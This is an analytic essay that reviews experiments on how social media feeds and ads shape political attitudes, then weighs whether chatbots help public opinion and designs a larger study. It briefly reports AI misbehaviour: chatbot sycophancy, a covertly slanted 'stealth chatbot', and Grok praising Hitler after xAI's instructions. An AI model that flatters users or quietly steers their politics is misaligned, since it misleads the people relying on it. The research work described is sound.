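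The loss of knowledge probably occurs because Facebook shows news to people who don't look for it. Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that those in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 10 of those minutes on other social media apps and only one on news apps. They also reported getting slightly less political information from television and news websites, perhaps because they had been reaching those outlets through Facebook.

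Leaving may also have reduced belief in some false stories. In the 2020 study, for instance, people who left Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent votes had been cast. But the overall improvement in telling true claims from false ones (0.042 SD) was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, and the French study found no effect on belief in false headlines.

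The results on polarization are the least consistent. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 SD in 2018 but made little difference in 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest this is because political news was so plentiful during the 2020 campaign. The Bosnian experiment took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other ethnic groups express regret, while those who left talked mostly with their own group. If so, a platform can worsen or improve relations between groups, depending on what people would hear without it.

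All these estimates apply to people willing to leave for the money offered. Facebook users received 10.6 million invitations to the 2020 study, and fewer than 20,000 people were in the main sample. The French figures are intention-to-treat effects and may underestimate the effect of staying off Facebook, since only 38% of those given the payment but no further advice reported staying off completely.

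### Putting posts in order of date

In the same election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects".

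A chronological feed has mixed effects, though. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. These changes could have had opposite effects on users. People also used some of the time they saved to browse TikTok and YouTube, where algorithms chose what they saw.

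In one of two related experiments, people whose Facebook feeds contained no reshared posts were no less polarized than others, though Iyer notes that they knew less about the news. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. This is fairly strong evidence that a few months of hearing mostly from one's own side on Facebook doesn't make people much more extreme.

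Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, collaborated on all these 2020 studies. It could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The findings may well be accurate, but the studies may have left out questions that Meta didn't want to ask.

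### Turning an algorithm on and off

Everyone in the chronological feed experiment had already used an algorithmic feed, often for years, so turning the algorithm off for three months might not have reversed any lasting influence it had on them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed.

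The researchers recruited 4,965 active US users in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. About three-quarters were already using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Everyone was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. By comparing users who switched feeds with users who had started on the same feed and stayed on it, the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

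| Outcome (SD) | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| All policy and news attitudes combined (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02* |
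| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00* | 0.00* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Turning the algorithm on shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to it considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Turning it off did not shift opinions back. About three times as many people were in the part of the experiment that tested turning it off, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a reversal. The published P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the effect of turning it off on the combined attitudes, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

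Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organizations. It also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who turned it off kept following the accounts they already followed. If Dana turned on the algorithmic feed and followed an activist she discovered there who opposes free buses, she would still see his posts after returning to the chronological feed.

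The shift probably came more from posts that the algorithm showed people directly than from the new accounts they followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. If those additional 3.7% of users accounted for the whole average shift of 0.12 SD, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD on average, which is implausible. This calculation leaves out people who already followed conservative accounts, some of whom may have added more. Follows better explain why an effect lasts, especially among people who have had years to collect them.

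Opinions can also last without reminders. Someone convinced that an investigation is unfair may go on thinking so even if she never sees another post about it. To measure how much the followed accounts matter, researchers could turn the algorithm off for all users and, for a random half, also hide the accounts those users had discovered through it.

Users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in serious news than the other group. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as users' wish to control what they see.

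The parties may still have moved further apart on policy, because the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Changing the posts people see

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, but Piccardi and colleagues changed only the prominence of hostile political posts. In a 2024 experiment, later published in *Science*, 1,256 US users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of people's feeds before the intervention.

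For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | Anger while using X (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −5.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) | +5.1 |

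The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, but the two experiments support each other because they found effects in opposite directions. About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few probably gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys within the feed and were gone by the final survey. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

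Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people visited X, liked posts or reshared them. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without people using it much less. But the estimates are imprecise. The reshare rate was 1.07% with added hostile posts and 0.52% without them. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to a company if it were real.

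Other researchers have hidden politicians' posts with an app that mimics X. In Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues' *The Elite Effect* (2026), people who used the app for 28 days around the 2024 US election became less susceptible to misinformation and reshared less material from unreliable sources. The results should be treated with caution because about half the participants dropped out, according to the *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*. People who enjoy political posts may have been more likely to abandon a feed without them.

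Adding content can also change opinions. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators. Some creators mostly discussed politics, while others made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned a political issue. A comparison group got recommendations for creators who almost never discussed politics. The main results are for participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering a quiz about their creators' non-political videos.

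Followers of both types of progressive creator shifted toward more liberal policy views by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with followers of the non-political creators. When the researchers let them choose a donation, they also gave more to liberal causes than to conservative ones. Creators who rarely mentioned politics influenced policy views about as much as those who mentioned it constantly, so each of their political videos probably had a larger effect. People also considered these creators more trustworthy.

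Part of the 0.1 SD difference arose because the comparison group, people assigned to non-political creators, became more conservative than people with no assignment. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes made people use social media about 10% more, at a time when right-leaning content was especially popular. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomize what else people saw. The study does show that even a recommendation to watch cooking videos can have political effects if it keeps people on a platform longer.

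### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, because effects described as "three years of polarization" in one paper and "close to zero" in another can differ little in size. Piccardi and colleagues describe their effect as equivalent to about three years of growth in US affective polarization. Allcott and colleagues put that growth at 0.021 SD a year, so three years would be about 0.06 SD. Allcott and colleagues' confidence interval for leaving Facebook runs from no effect to a reduction of 0.062 SD, so it only just includes an effect of that size. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures.

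Some of the remaining differences probably come from the platforms. Posts with links to political news made up only about 4% of what US adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. On X in 2023, about half the posts in participants' feeds were political, under a broader definition. An algorithm has more influence over politics when it has more political posts to rank. X's owner, rules and users have also changed repeatedly, so a result from 2023 may not apply to the platform today.

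Results also depend on when a study runs and what it measures. The Meta experiments took place during a presidential campaign, when people heard about politics from many sources and many had already made up their minds. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs during a quieter summer and asked for opinions on current events, which may be easier to change than party loyalty. Like the Meta studies, they found no effect on affective polarization.

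The length of the experiments alone explains little of the difference in their results, since a week of fewer hostile posts had a detectable effect and three months of chronological posts did not. The content that replaced the missing posts probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues replaced hostile posts with whatever came next in the feed, while the chronological feed reduced one kind of harmful content but increased another.

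### What individual randomization misses

Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook can measure only how their own use affects them. Their friends stay on it, politicians still write posts that will spread there, and newspapers still choose headlines that people will share. Both the people who leave and the control group therefore still live in a society that Facebook has shaped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that affective polarization would average 40 points in a country without Facebook. When everyone uses it, hostile posts in people's own feeds add 1 point, and changes in how friends, politicians and journalists behave add another 6, bringing the average to 47. If one person leaves while everyone else stays, her polarization drops to 46, so an experiment would correctly find an effect of 1 point. Closing Facebook for everyone would lower average polarization by 7 points.

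Experiments on individual users could also miss benefits. A person who leaves Facebook can still hear the news from friends who read it there, but if everyone left, that source would disappear too. Allcott and colleagues call such changes "general equilibrium" effects and warn that their experiment can't measure them. The same limit applies to experiments that reorder posts. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, politicians might write fewer of them, but nobody has a reason to change their behaviour when only a few hundred people have installed a browser extension that demotes such posts.

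Researchers could measure part of this by randomizing groups instead of individuals. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying whole groups of friends to leave a platform together. That would reveal effects that pass between friends, but not effects on national politicians or the press, which respond to the whole country. To study those, researchers would have to compare regions or countries, where random assignment is rarely possible.

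### The role of advertising

None of these experiments isolates the effect of advertising. Leaving Facebook removes the ads, but also the friends, groups and news. In the ranking experiments, both groups used a platform funded by ads.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that removed political ads from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The researchers detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. One likely reason is that most presidential ads were aimed at a party's own supporters, often to raise money. The experiment tested the effects of seeing political ads, not whether depending on advertising leads a platform to choose a more harmful feed.

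Critics of ad-driven platforms usually blame algorithms that rank posts by engagement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a direct test of such ranking in an artificial setting. Jason Burton and colleagues showed 1,000 Americans feeds of only three short posts and asked about their beliefs before and after. Of the five methods tested, choosing posts popular with a person's own political side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated those feeds as more insightful. Ranking that favoured posts approved by both liberals and conservatives increased agreement in some cases.

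Even if engagement ranking has the same effect on real platforms, advertising may not be the reason companies use it. A subscription service may also want people to keep coming back, and an owner may favour some content for political reasons. To separate these causes, researchers would need a platform to fund some users' accounts with ads and others' with subscriptions, and to let its engineers design the best feed for each source of income.

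## Are chatbots better for public opinion than social platforms, and what study would show it?

In March 2026 Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argued in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that chatbots will give experts and editors back some of the influence over public debate that they lost to ordinary users when social platforms let anyone publish. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes him describing chatbots' output as "heavily skewed towards expert opinion and communication styles".

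He also has a commercial reason for expecting this to last. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper quotes his argument that AI companies profit by selling something close to expert intelligence, and that partisan or false answers would make the product worse and bring legal trouble. A chatbot can also work through a person's doubts for as long as they like, while human experts have limited time and can be condescending. That may make it easier to accept a chatbot's answer without feeling one has lost an argument to someone who looks down on them.

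According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots. He expects only a marginal effect, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in where people get information.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides media into those that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, and those that make them converge, such as American network television in the 1960s. He puts chatbots in the second group because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context, though he has doubts, mainly because of sycophancy.

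In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts' authority. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and dismissed critics by pointing to his credentials. The two predictions may be compatible, because a chatbot that passes on the view of most researchers could increase the influence of expert opinion while making it harder for any one expert to demand deference.

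The weakest premise is that people use chatbots in place of social platforms. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) claims a benefit for people who turn to chatbots "instead of scrolling a feed". But the most common use he reports, by 42% of US adults, is searching for information, which suggests that chatbots often replace a search engine. The UK trials detected no difference between chatbots and search in what people learned. Williams could therefore be wrong about chatbots' effect on public opinion even if right about the quality of their answers.

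### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Later that month, Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, seemed to supply the missing evidence. It found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories that are overrepresented among people who post on social media. The opinion data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

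No people took part in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, writing for UnHerd (2026), explains that the users were language models, half of which had been told what to believe on the basis of survey data. They discussed political subjects with each chatbot, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated their final opinions with a fixed formula:

final opinion = 80% of the user's initial opinion + 20% of the chatbot's answer

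Suppose two users are at 9 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they are 8 points apart. The table applies the formula to invented chatbot answers.

| Chatbot's answers | User at 9 moves to | User at 1 moves to | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to both | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 to both | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 7 to the first, 3 to the second | 8.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 10 to the first, 0 to the second | 9.2 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

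Whenever both users get the same answer, the formula shrinks the distance between them by exactly a fifth, even if the answer is as extreme as the scale allows. The narrowing is therefore no evidence that a real person would change her mind.

In the formula, users move apart only if the chatbot's answers to them differ more than the users' own views do, as in the last row. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre when the chatbots knew their leanings, which implies that the chatbots didn't simply echo each user's position, at least in these conversations. Rosen-Birch's complaint that the article completely ignores sycophancy is therefore unfair, although a simulated user with one stated leaning is an easier test than a real user whose chatbot remembers months of conversations.

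His objection to the 20% is much stronger. Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where the chatbots were instructed to persuade. People who disagreed with those chatbots moved 15.2 points on a 100-point scale. If they started at around 25 and the chatbot argued for 100, they covered about a fifth of the distance. The figure may therefore be reasonable for a chatbot that openly takes a side, but it is little evidence of how far people would move when a chatbot is explaining a tax rule.

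Experiments on real people with default chatbots don't support a single figure either. In the 30 decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by about a fifth, but in *DeliberationBench* the spread of political opinions rose slightly. The formula also gives implausible results if it applies to every conversation. After ten conversations with a chatbot that always answers 5, the user who began at 9 would be at 5.4, and nearly 90% of the disagreement between the two users would be gone. Half of American adults have used a chatbot, but political disagreement in the US hasn't fallen by anything close to that much.

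Using language models to stand in for the public is another problem, because the models that Pohl and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how individuals revise their opinions. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. Here the simulation produced both what the users said and, through the formula, how their opinions changed.

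Burn-Murdoch discussed his data with one critic on the social network Bluesky. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British political blog From Arse to Elbow, reports that the exchange revealed two things: the survey questions were designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. This is only the critic's side, but if it's accurate, some of the movement "away from the extremes" was movement away from ordinary Democratic views.

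### When the consensus is wrong

Even if chatbots bring opinions together, people can agree on something false. Suppose one of Dana's neighbours thinks that fares cover 10% of the bus company's costs and another thinks 30%, when the truth is 20%. If a chatbot tells both of them 50% and they believe it, they will agree, but each will be off by 30 percentage points instead of 10.

Network television had this weakness. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the American South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that the same narrow range of news helped the US government wage a war based on lies. Williams accepts the general point, and Hvylya quotes him as saying that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might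 reduce the diversity of views in society.

Chatbots' answers also differ from expert opinion for reasons unrelated to evidence. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when it was presented as new. Some caution about change is reasonable because change has downsides, but a difference that large suggests that a chatbot asked about free buses might favour whatever Dana's town already does. Chatbots can also pick up a slant from their sources. Two news researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), warn that chatbots cite partisan websites in summaries that look neutral.

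Chatbot owners are a separate risk because they can quickly change what a chatbot tells its users. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, xAI instructed Grok in 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler. The company had to reverse many of the changes, and Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning in a later analysis. The Argument takes this as a sign that it is hard to turn a model against the mainstream liberal ideas in its training data. But xAI's change failed because it was so crude that everyone noticed, and a subtler one might last. Gizmodo observes that little or nothing could stop a company from instructing its chatbot to promote the company's political goals.

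On a social platform, users make different mistakes, which can pull opinion in different directions. A few companies make the leading chatbots and train them on overlapping data, so the chatbots' mistakes are more likely to pull opinion in the same direction. A study comparing chatbots with social feeds therefore has to measure whether people's beliefs become more accurate, as well as whether people agree more.

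### Why existing results can't settle it

Looking up the effect of chatbots and the effect of feeds may not be enough to compare them. The four results below come from large randomized experiments, and each reasonably answers the question its researchers asked.

| What changed | Who took part | Outcome, and when | Compared with | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation with a chatbot | US voters who had used the researchers' chatbot for weeks | Support for basic income, minutes later | A chat about autumn | 0.36 |
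| Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot | The same pool of voters | Support for basic income, at the end | An unmodified chatbot | 0.034 |
| Five extra weeks away from Facebook | US users who spent over 15 minutes a day on it | Affective polarization, at the end | Staying on Facebook | −0.031 |
| About seven weeks with X's algorithm turned on | US users of X who had chosen a chronological feed | Conservative attitudes, at the end | Keeping the chronological feed | 0.12 |

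A single chatbot conversation had three times the effect of X's algorithm, which had more than three times the effect of eight weeks with a slanted chatbot. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so someone could use the first to argue that chatbots are powerful or the second to argue that they are harmless.

Ten minutes of arguing about one policy and seven weeks of scrolling can't be measured in a common unit of exposure. The outcomes differ too, since support for basic income is easier to change than dislike of the other party. An effect measured within minutes has usually faded by the time a study lasting several weeks would measure it. Reporting every effect in standard deviations hides these differences but doesn't remove them.

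Other headline figures can't go into the table. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that chatbots shifted Canadian and Polish voters by about 10 points, but converting that into standard deviations would require knowing how spread out the voters' answers were.

The comparison column matters most because neither chatbot experiment shows what the same people would have believed if they had spent the time on a feed, and neither platform experiment offered people a chatbot instead. Finding out which is better requires comparing those two uses of the same time.

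### Swapping feed time for something else

A study could directly test the effect of replacing time on social platforms with time on a chatbot. Researchers would recruit several thousand people who spend at least an hour a day on social platforms, record their usual use for a few weeks, and then randomly assign them to four groups for six months. One group would carry on as before. The other three would cut their feed time by 30 minutes a day, with a phone app enforcing the limit. One of these three would get a chatbot to use in the freed time, one would get a puzzle app, and one would get no replacement.

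Suppose affective polarization ended up as follows, in invented numbers on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Affective polarization after six months |
|---|---|
| Usual feed | 47.0 |
| Less feed, nothing assigned | 46.0 |
| Less feed, puzzles | 45.5 |
| Less feed, chatbot | 45.5 |

Swapping a feed for a chatbot reduced polarization by 1.5 points, but most of the benefit came from using the feed less, and puzzles did just as well as the chatbot. If the study had compared only people who kept their feed with people who switched to the chatbot, researchers would have attributed the effect of time away from the feed to the chatbot. The group with no assigned activity also shows what people do on their own, which may include opening other social apps.

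People in the chatbot group should be free to ask about anything. If researchers required political conversations, they could measure the effects of those conversations but not how rarely people choose to have them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, so people who already follow the news may ask about it while others ask for recipes. Researchers could test this by comparing the chatbots' effect on people who followed the news before the study with their effect on those who didn't. They should also assign participants to chatbots from several companies, or the result may reflect one company's choices.

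In *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, Oh proposes a simpler experiment that also lasts six months. One group would get a default chatbot, a second would get the same chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives, and a third would get no chatbot and keep its normal media habits. Comparing the two chatbot groups could show whether sycophancy pushes people apart over time. But the experiment wouldn't change anyone's social media feed, so it would measure the effect of adding a chatbot and couldn't show whether chatbots are better than feeds. Oh also expects some of the control group to use other AI tools, which is almost certain now that so many people have them.

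All groups would answer the same surveys at the start, after one, three and six months, and three months after the study ended. The surveys would cover policy positions, warmth towards each party, factual knowledge and confidence in that knowledge. Researchers could use the policy positions to calculate how extreme participants' views are and how widely they vary. To measure discussion quality, they could have each participant discuss a local issue with a stranger who disagrees, and have raters who don't know which group the participant was in score the transcript.

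Knowledge is harder to test when experts may be wrong. The study could therefore include questions about the near future, such as next quarter's unemployment rate or whether a bill will pass. Participants would give probabilities, which researchers would score against what happened. A chatbot would get no credit for repeating a mistaken consensus.

The outcomes may well conflict. People who left Facebook in 2020 knew less about the news afterwards, so the chatbot group could finish the study less polarized but less informed. Researchers should state which outcomes matter most to them before they see the data, because statistical methods can't determine how much lost knowledge a drop in polarization is worth.

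### Separating conversation from advertising

If the chatbot group did better than the puzzle group, the reason might be that dialogue is better for people than scrolling, or that the chatbot's maker didn't depend on advertisers. Williams's argument relies on both explanations, because it is partly about what a chatbot says and partly about how its maker earns money. To separate the two, researchers would need four products, a chatbot and a social feed, each in a version funded by advertising and a version without it.

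| Invented affective polarization after six months | Funded by advertising | No advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| Chatbot | 45.5 | 43.5 |

The usual comparison, between a feed with ads and a chatbot without them, changes both the format and the funding. In this example, the difference is 3.5 points, of which 2 come from the funding and 1.5 from the format. If those figures held, a chatbot that began to depend on advertising would lose more than half of its advantage.

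Advertising may also change what a company builds, so a study couldn't measure its full effect just by adding banner ads to a chatbot or hiding them from a feed. Two teams would have to start with the same feed and adjust it every week, one to raise advertising income and the other to get subscribers to renew. Two more teams would do the same with a chatbot. The products would need some months to diverge before researchers assigned participants to them.

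An AI company could run a cheaper version by removing ads for a random half of its free users. It would have to give both groups the same model and message limits, which often differ between free and paid plans. The test could show how seeing ads affects users, but it would miss any changes that advertising makes to the product for everyone.

The effect of advertising might also depend on the format. Ads between posts may do much less harm than a sponsor who can influence a chatbot's answers. Researchers could detect this as an interaction, meaning that the gap between ads and no ads is larger for chatbots than for feeds. With groups of equal size, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of the same size.

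### Randomizing communities

Like the experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook, this study would miss effects that appear only when many people switch together. Researchers could capture some of these effects by randomizing in two steps. They would first randomly assign whole communities, such as small towns or university campuses, to have either many or few residents switch to a chatbot, then randomly choose which residents switch. Comparing people who kept their usual feeds in the two kinds of community would show whether a person benefits when those around her switch. For example, if Dana's neighbours switched and became better informed, she might hear fewer false rumours without ever using a chatbot.

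The study would still miss some consequences. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which AI summaries in Google's search results cut clicks to other websites by 38%. Newspapers that lose readers may employ fewer reporters, and chatbots would then have fewer accurate reports to draw on. This harm would build up over years and reach every community, including those in the control group.

### Company logs and the law

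Surveys rely on people's memories of what they saw, and those memories are unreliable. With logs from the companies, researchers could check whether participants cut their feed time, which posts disappeared from their feeds, what they asked the chatbot and whether its answers were accurate. They could also tell whether a company had changed its model or its feed algorithm during the study.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal right to such data. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks such as harm to elections or civic debate. They can request records of what users saw and the results of tests a company has run. The rule covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It covers a stand-alone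 chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or a search function within it, as a very large platform or search engine.

The Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment. The United States has no comparable federal law, so researchers there need either a company's cooperation, as in the Meta studies of 2020, or the help of its users. EU data protection law also entitles people to a copy of their own data, which they can pass on to researchers. That route may be the most practical for the study proposed here, because participants have already agreed to take part.

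For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. AI models from two companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers found that the answers depended on who was asking. An outside auditor with a fresh account would have missed this, as would a simulation with invented users. The audit did not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

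Privacy limits what researchers should collect. Oh suggests recording only the topics of people's questions unless they separately consent to having the text kept. That would protect participants who confide in a chatbot about their health or marriage, but researchers can't tell from a topic label whether an answer was slanted. As a compromise, software on each participant's phone could score every political answer for accuracy and slant, and send the researchers only the scores.

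### How many people it would take

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a starting point for the size of the study. Its estimate for the stealth chatbot had a standard error (the typical amount by which chance throws an estimate off) of about 0.018 SD. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. With the usual two-sided test, the smallest effect that meets this standard is:

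smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

For a study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. The standard error here is 0.018 SD, so the true effect would have to be about 0.05 SD. Velez and colleagues found a smaller effect, 0.034 SD. If that is the true effect, a study of the same size would detect it slightly less than half the time.

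To detect 0.034 with 80% power, the standard error would have to fall from 0.018 to about 0.012 (0.034 ÷ 2.8). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the sample would have to be about 2.2 times as large, or (0.018 ÷ 0.01214)². About 5,600 people would have to complete the study instead of 2,566. A fifth of the original participants were in the overt group, which this comparison doesn't use, so a study with only the other two groups would need about 4,500.

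The study proposed here has four groups of roughly 2,250 people each, so about 9,000 people need to finish it. More than 11,000 would need to start, if dropout is no worse than in the eight-week experiment. If voters responded to emails at the same rate as in that experiment, researchers would have to email more than 17 million of them.

Even this is optimistic, because affective polarization may be harder to measure as precisely as the eight-week experiment measured opinions about basic income. That experiment was unusually precise for its size because people's earlier answers predicted their final ones very well. Its standard error implies that such background data explained more than four-fifths of the variation in final opinions. The 2020 Facebook experiment had nearly 20,000 people, but its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.016 SD for affective polarization, hardly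 better than Velez and colleagues achieved with far fewer people. The uneven split between the Facebook experiment's groups explains only part of this lack of precision.

The study needs even more participants if some ignore their instructions. If assignment to the chatbot group changes the habits of only half its members, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples. Randomizing communities also increases the required sample, because neighbours resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. With 50 participants per community and a correlation of 0.02 between their answers, researchers would need about twice as many people as if they randomized individuals.

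Oh proposes 600 to 900 people in three groups. Even with the precision of the eight-week experiment and no dropout, that study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 to 0.11 SD or more between two groups. It could easily miss a chatbot effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. The larger study could be useful even if it found no difference. With a standard error of 0.012 SD, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.024 SD, which would rule out an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.
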